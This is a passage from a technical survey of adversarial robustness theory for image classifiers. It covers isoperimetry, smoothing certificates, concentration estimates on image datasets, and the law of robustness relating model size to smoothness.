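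In the example with σ = 0.25 and p1 = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. At least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.32 of an input that the base classifier gets wrong, but shifting all the copies by the same vector cannot change the majority prediction if the vector is shorter than 0.32. A smoothed classifier can therefore be certified even when its base classifier is fragile. The certificate also needs no assumption about the distribution of the photographs, because the bell curve comes from the added noise.

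### Why the best classifiers are nearly flat

Dobriban and colleagues used the isoperimetric inequality and the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that, when two classes are bell curves of equal width, any classifier can be replaced by one with a flat boundary whose ordinary error and error under attack are no higher. Suppose class A is on the left and class B is on the right. They first replace the region labelled A with a half-space on the left that has the same probability under class B. This keeps the ordinary error on B unchanged, and by the inequality the error under attack cannot rise. They then treat the region labelled B in the same way, using the probability under class A. By the lemma, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space, and any overlap can go to either class, which leaves a flat boundary.

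A small departure from a flat boundary can greatly increase robust error. Suppose each class centre is 2 from the midpoint, with σ = ε = 1, and a classifier uses the best flat boundary but also assigns a strip of width 0.01 through the centre of class B to class A. Its ordinary error rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%, but its robust error rises from 15.9% to about 50%, because more than two thirds of class B lies within 1 of the strip.

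Dobriban and colleagues also proved a stability result that limits how far a classifier with low robust error can be from one with a flat boundary. It applies to one-dimensional data and classifiers whose regions are unions of intervals, each more than 2ε wide. For each region, they measure the probability mass that would have to be reassigned to turn the region into a half-line. The robust error exceeds the Bayes error by at least an amount proportional to the squares of these masses.

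This supports their conclusion that a complicated boundary brings no benefit in this setting, but it gives little information about how flat a given classifier must be. The constant in the bound is unspecified, and the comparison is with the lowest possible ordinary error, which is below even the lowest possible robust error. With m = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, these are 2.3% and 2.9%, so the theorem allows some curved alternatives. Image classes are not bell curves of equal width, and the result does not imply that the best classifier for photographs is linear.

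### Random weights instead of random inputs

The theorems so far rely on assumptions about the inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) instead fixes one input and applies isoperimetry to the random weights of an untrained network. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image. Each position holds a vector of d numbers, such as the three colour values of a pixel.

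Common initialization methods draw weights from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so randomly rotating the first layer's weights does not change their distribution. Rotating these weights has the same effect on the output as rotating the input vectors the opposite way. Drawing a random network is therefore equivalent to fixing a network and applying the same random rotation to the input vector at every position.

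Suppose the network has a single output, and its sign gives the class. If d is even and the activation functions are odd, meaning that negating their input negates their output, then half of all the rotated inputs give a positive output and half give a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to both halves. With high probability, a small perturbation can therefore change the class of the original input. The required perturbation is on the order of the input's length divided by √d, and it can be smaller if the vectors at different positions point in many different directions. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth whose layers have enough channels.

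The theorem's constants limit what it implies for images. For it to hold with 99% probability, the perturbation may have to be as large as 13/√(d − 2) times the length of the input. With only three colour values per pixel (d = 3), this factor is 13. If the first layer processes separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, d is 768 and the factor falls to at most 0.47. That is still a large change, although it is smaller for images whose patches differ greatly.

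Training also adapts the weights to the data, so their distribution is no longer the same in every direction, and the proof does not cover the trained network. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation, whereas earlier results for fully connected random networks showed that gradient descent can find one. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats whether a nearby failure exists and whether a given attack can reach it as separate questions.

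## Whether image data meet the assumptions of the argument

The theorem about the pixel cube applies only to classes that spread over much of the cube, and the theorems about existing errors apply only to distributions with concentration of measure. Photographs may satisfy neither condition. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume.

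### What a robust classifier requires of its classes

Pal and colleagues scale all inputs to lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A class is localized, with parameters C, ε and δ, if some set contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class but has a volume of at most

C·exp(−nε).

If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 radius ε, then at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are localized with Kδ in place of δ, and C is the volume of the largest region.

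Suppose the robust error on some class is at most δ, and let A be the region the classifier assigns to that class. The classifier is robust at an input only if the ball of radius ε around the input lies inside A, so at least a share 1 − δ of the class lies in the part of A that is at least ε from the edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of the sum of two sets, implies that this inner part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most exp(−nε), most of the class lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in n, which means the class is localized. The proof assumes that no input lies within ε of the edge of the unit ball.

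A class can meet this requirement even if it looks widely spread. For example, a class that evenly fills a ball of radius 0.99 inside the unit ball occupies only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the unit ball's volume in 3,072 dimensions, so it counts as localized with ε = 0.01. Conversely, a classifier that always returns "dog" has a robust error of 5% if 95% of the inputs are dogs, but its "dog" region is the whole ball, so C is large and the theorem implies little about the dogs.

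How a class is distributed within its region matters more than the region's shape. In an example adapted from Pal and colleagues, two equally common classes occupy opposite halves of a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and the classifier's boundary is the equator. If each class fills its half evenly, about 68% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the equator. If instead each input's distance from the pole of its half is uniformly distributed between zero and a quarter of the circumference, only 6.4% do. The classes still touch, but most of each class is far from the other. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to this second case because it requires a bounded density, and the density here is infinite at the poles.

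Localization alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because all the classes could be localized in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If these conditions hold, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

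To construct the classifier, one expands every set by ε and assigns each class its expanded set, minus any overlap with another class's expanded set. If an input in Sₖ is more than 2ε from every other set, the entire ball of radius ε around it gets the label k. At most δ + γ of each class lacks this protection.

The classifier is robust because the sets are separated, and its construction never uses their volume. Small volume follows from separation, because in high dimensions a set that stays clear of its neighbours can fill only a tiny part of the space. The classifier resembles the nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues but tolerates a small share of conflicting inputs. The main limitation of both is that one must know the sets to build them. Pal and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists and gives no general way to find one.

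### Certificates for data near subspaces

One kind of localized class lies close to a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, suppose the first coordinate is almost zero in class A, the second is almost zero in class B, and each class's other coordinates vary freely between −1 and 1. The two classes cross, so the distance between them is zero, but an input of class A is at risk only if its second coordinate is also close to zero. Pal and colleagues showed that some classifier has a robust error of at most 2ε plus half the thickness of the classes, or about 2% for very thin classes at ε = 0.01.

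For data of this kind, they built a classifier with its own certificate. It approximates an input x by a weighted sum of a few training examples, and a parameter λ sets the penalty on the remainder. Equivalently, it finds the point nearest to λx in the polyhedron of all vectors whose dot product with every training example lies between −1 and 1. The face containing that point corresponds to certain training examples, and the classifier returns the most common label among them.

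All inputs that project onto the same face after scaling get the same label, and the set of these inputs is the certificate. With two training examples, (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, the polyhedron is a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. For λ = 2, the input (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.8, 0.2), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.2) on the right-hand side. This side corresponds to the class A example, so the prediction is A. The same holds for every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker therefore can't change the prediction by increasing the first coordinate, but can by lowering it by slightly more than 0.4.

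A certificate of this shape can cover very large perturbations in some directions. It is valid for any data because it depends only on the geometry of the projection. The subspace assumption matters for accuracy, because it is why we expect the selected training examples to have the right label. However, finding the largest ℓ2 ball inside the certified region requires a constraint for every corner of a face, and in high dimensions there can be far too many corners.

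Pal and colleagues therefore compared the polyhedral classifier with randomized smoothing indirectly. They used 10,000 training images from MNIST, scaled each image to a length of 1, and reached about 97% accuracy. The certified accuracy of smoothing fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed classifier with perturbations that stayed inside the polyhedral certificates. When these perturbations had a length of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy also fell below 10%, while the polyhedral classifier's predictions could not change.

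This shows that the polyhedral method can certify perturbations that defeat a smoothed classifier, but not that the polyhedral method is more robust overall. The attacks were confined to regions where the polyhedral classifier is guaranteed not to change its prediction, and smoothing certifies some perturbations that the polyhedral method does not. The smoothing baseline was also weak. It used only 100 noisy copies of each image to estimate the vote, so even a unanimous vote could not certify a radius above about 1.5σ, and Pal and colleagues state that they did not tune either method. Computing the polyhedral certificate took 11.7 seconds per image on one processor. Pal and colleagues suggest extending the approach to curved surfaces, since real images may not lie near flat subspaces.

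### Measuring concentration on image collections

Testing the argument from existing errors requires knowing only the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error set of a given size, not the shape of the classes. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated this share from samples of images. An attack counts as a success here only if the classifier gets the true class of the perturbed image wrong.

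Searching all sets is impossible, and a very complicated set could fit chance gaps between the sampled images. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore limited the search to simple sets. For ℓ∞ distance, they covered dense clusters of images with a fixed number of boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 distance, they used a union of balls as the error set. They proved that the best set of each form approaches the true minimum as the number of boxes or balls and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates. But their search was heuristic and could miss the best set.

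Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched half-spaces instead. They first extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bell curves whose spread differs between directions. For ℓ2 distance, the formula stays the same, except that σ becomes the standard deviation in the widest direction. The slowest-growing error set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. They therefore searched for slow-growing half-spaces on real images by starting from the directions in which the images vary most.

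In a test on artificial data, the choice of sets greatly affected the estimate. For a 784-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an error set of 5% must grow to at least 25.95% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1. Using half-spaces gave an estimate of 26.4%, while the 2019 method gave 89.8%. The next table compares the two methods on images. Each entry gives the share of test images in the error set, then the share within the stated ℓ∞ radius of it.

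| Collection | Radius | 2019 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% to 10.17% | 5.23% to 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |

Every entry is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a set with a lower value may exist. Half of each collection was used to choose the half-space and the other half to measure it, so the 2021 figures do not merely reflect a good fit to the first half. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration of measure therefore cannot force the robust error of a classifier with 5% ordinary error above about 6%.

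Classifiers of the time were far less robust. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues had an ordinary error of 12.7% and failed on 53.0% of images under attack. When Mahloujifar and colleagues set the minimum size of the error set to match that ordinary error, they found a set of 14.2% that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the network by Madry and colleagues failed on 10.7% of images, close to the 8.3% that the 2019 method gave as the best achievable error. The half-space estimate of 1.75%, at almost the same ordinary error, shows that the network was not near the limit, although Mahloujifar and colleagues had taken the small gap between 10.7% and 8.3% as a sign that it was.

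These estimates rule out only one explanation for poor robustness. They describe a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the error set, even on perturbed images, but neither paper shows how to learn one. They also do not measure how close the true classes are, because a changed prediction is not an error if the new prediction is correct. The argument that a robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10 therefore also depends on the measured gaps between the classes.

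### Where classifiers make their errors

A half-space that grows slowly may be an unrealistic error set. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the 5% of images with the highest brightness at one particular pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 8/255 can raise that pixel by only 8 brightness levels, so it can push few other images into the error set. But no trained classifier makes errors like this. The estimates ignore the labels, so they may place the errors on images that everyone finds easy to classify.

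Zhang and Evans addressed this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) by restricting the error set to images whose labels people dispute. They used a dataset in which many annotators had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is 1, minus the share of annotators who chose the assigned label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 60% of annotators choose "cat" and 40% choose "dog", an image labelled "cat" has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. If all of them choose "cat", its uncertainty is zero.

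Zhang and Evans found that the images leading classifiers get wrong have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen images. They therefore searched only for error sets whose average label uncertainty is above a chosen threshold. This restriction can raise the estimated minimum but never lower it, and it gives a more realistic limit for classifiers whose errors resemble people's. The limit depends on the annotators, who labelled the test images but not every perturbed version of them.

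The slow growth of these error sets is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that trained networks come close to the limit set by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, because the two results concern distributions of very different widths. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% when expanded by an ℓ2 radius of 0.49. If the images followed a Gaussian distribution, such slow growth would require a standard deviation of about 8 in the widest direction. Ford and colleagues examined noisy copies of a single photograph. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a classifier that errs on 5.14% of the copies has an error within 0.49 of more than 99.9% of them.

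The inequality therefore links a network's errors on noisy images to its errors under attack, but it does not explain why the network makes so many errors on noisy images. The estimates for whole image collections give no reason why it must make so many. A network that made far fewer could have its nearest errors much farther away and still satisfy the inequality.

### The volume of image classes at higher resolution

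*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests the theory on images with more pixels than those in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Its three datasets are VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes), and ResynthDB (17,411 artificial images that a classifier must assign to one of ten image generators). The researchers shrank the same images to several sizes to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content the same.

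To estimate the volume of a class, they enclosed its images in a box. The sides of the box follow the principal components of the class, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The length of each side is the difference between the largest and smallest value along that direction. If the box has volume V in n dimensions, the exponent of the class is

λ = −ln(V)/n.

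The geometric mean of the side lengths is then e^(−λ), on a scale where one pixel's full range is 1. Volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions if λ stays constant, and faster if λ rises. The table shows the average λ of the classes and the λ of a box around the whole collection.

| Collection | Classes, 32×32 | Classes, 96×96 | Whole collection, 32×32 | Whole collection, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
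| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. The peak density of a class in a box of volume V is at least 1/V, which grows so fast as V shrinks that the cube theorem gives no information at realistic radii. With VegSeed's average exponent at 32×32, the theorem would become informative only if an attacker could change the pixels by a root mean square of about half their full range. At 96×96, the change would need to be about 96% of the range. The attacks in the study typically changed pixels by 1% of the range or less.

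Most of the exponent comes from the collection as a whole, not from the individual classes. At 96×96, the box around all of VegSeed has an exponent of 2.31, and the average class adds only 0.60. Seed photographs occupy a tiny part of the pixel cube mainly because neighbouring pixels are alike, which is true of every class. Pal and colleagues found that localization is insufficient when classes are localized in the same small part of the cube. The researchers also found that class boxes shrink relative to the collection's box as resolution rises, but this does not show whether the classes lie apart. They regard class separation, in the strong sense used by Pal and colleagues, as generally intractable to check on real images.

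The volume estimate needs far more images than the 300 per class in VegSeed. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values, and a box around fewer images than that is flat in some directions, so its volume is zero. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered versions of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

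Even 30,000 independent images would only slightly outnumber the dimensions at 96×96, and random samples of that size underestimate the variation in the narrowest directions. For independent samples from a bell curve, this effect alone would raise λ by nearly 0.4 between 32×32 and 96×96. The measured increase for VegSeed is 2.11, so the shortage of samples probably does not account for all of it. But the altered versions of 300 photographs are far from independent, which could make the bias larger. The box is guaranteed to contain the sampled images, but new photographs of the same class could fall outside it.

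A higher exponent does not necessarily make robustness easier. Enlarging images by repeating every pixel places them all in a flat subspace with zero volume, so λ becomes infinite. Yet Shafahi and colleagues proved that this enlargement leaves the limit on robustness unchanged relative to the length of the images. The rising exponents show that the cube theorem does not apply, but they are poor evidence that a robust classifier exists.

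### Attacks on larger images

The study then attacked trained networks at four image sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400. It combined four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning the input, giving 192 networks in total. For each network, it recorded the mean squared error (MSE), or average squared change per colour value, needed for the attack to succeed on 90% of the correctly classified images. The required MSE fell as the number of dimensions increased, so the study concludes that attacks become easier in higher dimensions.

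The conclusion depends on measuring perturbations by mean squared error (MSE). The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is √(n·MSE), where n is the number of values in the image. Because n is 39 times as large at 400×400 as at 64×64, the required ℓ2 distance grows if the required MSE falls by less than a factor of 39. The table gives both measures for the most robust network in each collection, whose design may differ between image sizes. It also gives them for an undefended network that uses image features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with text.

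| Network | MSE at 64×64, in millionths | MSE at 400×400, in millionths | ℓ2 at 64×64 | ℓ2 at 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust | 667 | 43.2 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, most robust | 315 | 56.6 | 1.97 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 71.1 | 3.28 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| VegSeed, undefended CLIP | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The required ℓ2 distance grew for every network on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of the eight networks based on MobileNet and ResNet-50, stayed level for the eighth, and grew for the other two designs. For an undefended MobileNet, it fell from 0.30 to 0.20. The most robust networks were also weakest on ResynthDB at every size. Its classes come from generators that received the same 100 text prompts, so the classes probably differ mainly in faint traces that a small perturbation can remove.

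Neither measure is clearly better. A certificate with a fixed ℓ2 radius becomes easier to obtain as the distance needed for an attack grows. But the distances between images also grow with image width, by a factor of about 6.25 from 64×64 to 400×400. The distance needed to attack the undefended CLIP network only doubled, so the network became less robust relative to the distances between images. Resizing may explain part of this, because CLIP first converts every image to 224×224 pixels. At 64×64, the attacker can make only changes that remain after enlargement.

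The study also extends the cube theorem to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. If the classifier gives every label at least a share V₀ of the cube, the extra ℓ2 distance needed is at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), regardless of dimension. For V₀ = 0.1, this is 0.86. The theorem again requires a bounded density, so it gives no information for the measured classes. In the experiments on the most robust networks, forcing a particular label took on average 1.5 to 2 times the ℓ2 distance of an ordinary attack. This ratio fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400×400 than at 64×64.

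The researchers leave open whether the MSE falls because of high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of images or the networks. The averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the networks are the cause. A network for 64×64 images can also classify 256×256 images if one first averages each 4×4 block of pixels, and it then withstands at least the same MSE as before. Its accuracy also stays the same if the averaged images resemble the study's own small images.

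Measured by MSE, the best possible classifier with that accuracy therefore cannot become easier to attack as images get larger. Yet on VegSeed, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell from 667 millionths at 64×64 to 74 millionths at 256×256. Networks trained on the smaller, averaged images often had lower ordinary accuracy. But if the attacks were about equally strong at both sizes, a classifier that withstands larger perturbations exists for the 256×256 images, and training on those images did not produce it.

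## How isoperimetry links robustness to model size

A network may also fail to become robust because it has too few parameters. A model with n parameters can usually fit n training examples exactly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

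Their theorem, the law of robustness, concerns a model with p parameters and a single numerical output. The n training labels lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs have a typical length of about 1. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is below v by an amount η, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

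(η/√v) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed v and η, a model with about n parameters has an L of order √d or more, and an L of order 1 requires about nd parameters.

### The conditions

The labels must contain noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of labels of −1 and 1 were flipped at random, v would be 0.13, and a model with a training error below that would have partly fitted the wrong labels. Without noise, the true labels might follow a smooth function that a small model can represent, so no such lower bound could hold.

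The parameters must also be limited in size, and a small change in them must have a limited effect on the output. Otherwise a single number with enough digits could encode the whole training set, and the number of parameters would be a poor measure of what the network can store. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can violate the law if their parameters are unlimited. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a proof by Shmalo that two-layer networks need no such limit when the inputs follow a bell curve.

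Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, in the following form. For every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its mean by t or more is at most

2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The constant c grows with the spread of the distribution. It is 1 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction and samples that typically have length 1. The law also covers a mixture of a few such distributions, for example one for each class.

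### Why smooth functions rarely match noisy labels

In the simplest case, each label is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model must match all of them. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before the data are drawn and has a mean of at most 0. To match the labels, it must exceed its mean by at least 1 at every example labelled 1. By isoperimetry, the probability that it does so at a random input is at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, the bound is about 4 in 10 million. If the mean is above 0, the same argument applies to the examples labelled −1.

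About half of the examples have the label that the function rarely matches. The examples are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the chance of matching all n labels is exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

Training selects one of many functions based on the data. If there are N functions, the chance that at least one matches all the labels is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters has infinitely many settings, but rounding each parameter to one of m values barely changes the function. This gives N = mᵖ, so ln N = p·ln m. A smooth fit therefore needs p to be at least about nd/L², or equivalently L to be at least about √(nd/p).

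Real labels are partly predictable, so the full proof considers only their noise. A model can get its training error below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. The noise averages out against a constant output, so this correlation must come from the output's deviations from its mean, which isoperimetry limits to about L/√d. The same count over all functions then gives the law.

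The law is close to the best possible. In high dimension, random inputs of length 1 are almost all about 1.41 apart. A model can store the n examples and place a bump around each one, with height equal to the example's label and falling to zero at a distance of 0.5. This model fits every label with L = 2 and n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto a quarter of the dimensions first cuts the parameters to about a quarter but halves the distances between examples, so L doubles, as the law predicts.

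### The scale for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. This is only a rough guide to the number of parameters required. With the constants in the Bubeck and Sellke conference paper, the theorem guarantees that L exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters, even if η is 1 and we ignore the logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke did not try to optimize these constants, so the number of parameters actually required may be much higher.

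An L of order 1 is also far stricter than the usual robustness tests require. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 14 from the average image in ℓ2 distance. If that distance is scaled to 1, the score of a function with L = 1 can change by 1 only over the full distance of 14. The common test radius is 0.141, a hundredth of that. A score of 1 stays positive throughout this radius if L is below about 98. For a model with at least n parameters, the law's lower bound on L is at most about √d, or 55, so the law does not rule out robustness at the common radius.

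The relevant dimension may also be much lower than 3,072, because neighbouring pixels are alike and images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, the law would give an estimate of 2 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke warn that these dimension estimates may not suit the law, since isoperimetry also depends on scale. A sphere of radius one half behaves as if it had four times as many dimensions.

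The figure may be even lower when estimated from the widest direction of the data. For a bell curve, c depends on the largest standard deviation in any direction, and d/c is the squared ratio of the typical length to that standard deviation. The slow-growing error set that Mahloujifar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8. With a typical length of 14, d/c is about 3, and the law's scale falls to roughly 150,000 parameters. Dividing the images into more compact groups would raise d/c, but the theorem allows few groups, and at 95% confidence its stated condition on their number fails for 50,000 examples even with a single group.

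Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times below the number of pixel values and estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of 2021 had. But the estimate of 40 dimensions gives about 560 million, which is within the range of those networks. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

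### What a smooth fit does not guarantee

The law gives a minimum size for robustness, but a model that exceeds it may still not be robust. Peter cites a result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size, whereas some models that approximate wide networks reach the law's limit at about nd parameters.

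A smooth fit to the training set can also be useless on new inputs. The model made of bumps returns zero on almost every new input, because new inputs are a distance of about 1.41 from every stored example. No smooth model can avoid this problem if all inputs come from one isoperimetric distribution with c = 1, because any function with L of order 1 is nearly constant there. A smooth model can be accurate if the inputs come from a mixture of compact, separated distributions with one class each, because it can be nearly constant on each class and still differ between classes.

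A robust model also does not have to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one can avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite supporting experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter. The law still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one.

### More examples and more varied sources

Doubling the number of independent examples doubles the number of parameters needed to fit them below the noise level with the same L. If the model stays the same size, the smallest possible L rises by a factor of √2. An exact copy of an example with the same label adds nothing to fit, but related examples can still add as much as independent ones. Peter proved that the law keeps the same rate when each input depends on the previous one, if the noise in each label is independent and there are enough examples.

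More examples also help generalization. Bubeck and Sellke proved that the gap between training and test loss is at most of the order of the larger of L√(cp/(nd)) and 1/√n. For a model of fixed size and smoothness, quadrupling the number of examples halves this bound. The model also becomes less able to fit wrong labels, but fitting them does not help on new inputs.

Variety between sources affects the law through c. In Bubeck and Sellke's version for mixtures, the most widely spread component sets c for the whole mixture. Peter replaced this value with the weighted average of the components' values, which works if the sample is large enough to contain the components in roughly their true proportions. Suppose 90% of inputs come from a distribution with c = 1 and 10% from one with c = 100. The original version gives a bound on L that is 10 times lower than if c were 1 throughout, while Peter's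 gives one only 3.3 times lower. A small, widely spread part of the data therefore weakens the bound much less than it does in the original theorem.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues proved without the isoperimetry condition that L is at least of order η√(n/p) for any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The factor √d disappears because a smooth function doesn't have to be nearly constant on such a distribution. For example, if all inputs lie on one line through the ball, the other dimensions make no difference.

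Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and note that models with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But their theorem does not show that a smooth fit of this size exists for a given dataset. It also provides little information about robustness. They showed separately that a model needs at least about nη² parameters to fit below the noise level. For any model at least that large, η√(n/p) is at most of order 1, and a function that takes both −1 and 1 inside the ball already has an L of at least 1.

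Wu and colleagues also proved that L is at least of order η·n^(1/d) for models of any size. As n grows, the examples get closer together, and the function must be steep to fit close neighbours with different noisy labels. They call this "the curse of big data" and suggest that removing examples may help when a dataset is very large for its dimension. For CIFAR-10, however, n^(1/d) is 1.004 with 3,072 dimensions and 1.31 with 40. Ten times as many images would raise the second value only to 1.39, so this effect is a poor reason to collect fewer images.

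### From smooth functions to stable classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all the classifier's scores by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. This average can hide fragile inputs. If half of the inputs lie 0.02 from the boundary and half lie 0.38 from it, the stability is 0.20, but half of the predictions are not robust at a radius of 0.141. The average also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

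The theorem covers a finite set of N two-class classifiers on isoperimetric inputs, and p now stands for ln N, which must be at least n. Suppose that even the best classifier in the set has a positive error rate on new inputs. With enough examples, any classifier whose training error is lower than that rate by η then has, with high probability, a stability of at most order

(1/η) · √(cp/(nd)),

or of order √(c·ln(1/η)/d) if that is larger. With p close to n, stability is at most of order 1/√d, and a stability of order 1 requires p to be about nd. The proof replaces the classifier with the distance to its boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so isoperimetry applies to it.

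Isoperimetry also limits stability, whatever the size of the model. If inputs follow a bell curve in d = 3,072 dimensions and have a typical length of 1, a classifier with a stability of 0.1 must give the rarer label to fewer than 1 in 10 million of them. When all inputs come from this one distribution, no model can separate two equally common classes with a stability much above 1/√d, or 0.018. High stability and high accuracy are compatible only when inputs come from a mixture of distributions, which the theorem also covers.

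For networks with continuous parameters, a tiny change in a parameter can flip every prediction when the scores are close to zero. The theorem therefore needs another measure for these networks, the average absolute score divided by the Lipschitz constant L. With two classes and a single score, this is the average radius that a Lipschitz certificate guarantees. A similar bound holds for this measure, so a network needs on the order of nd parameters to fit noisy labels with a large average certified radius.

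The experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with widths of 128 to 1,024. The researchers trained the networks to at least 99% training accuracy and excluded the narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which did not reach that level. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The stability values are estimates from attacks, not certified distances.

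These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it closely, because the theorem sets a minimum size and does not imply that every increase in size will help. The largest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, yet stability had already levelled off. In a further experiment on synthetic Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, stability again rose with width and levelled off when the spread was small enough for c to be of order 1. With a larger spread, stability rose and fell irregularly and was lower for the widest networks.

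## Why robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning

A training set can be large enough to teach a classifier to label ordinary inputs but too small to teach it robustness, even if a perfectly robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two equally common classes with bell-curve distributions. The classes have centres θ and −θ in d dimensions, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. The learner does not know θ, whose coordinates have a typical size of 1.

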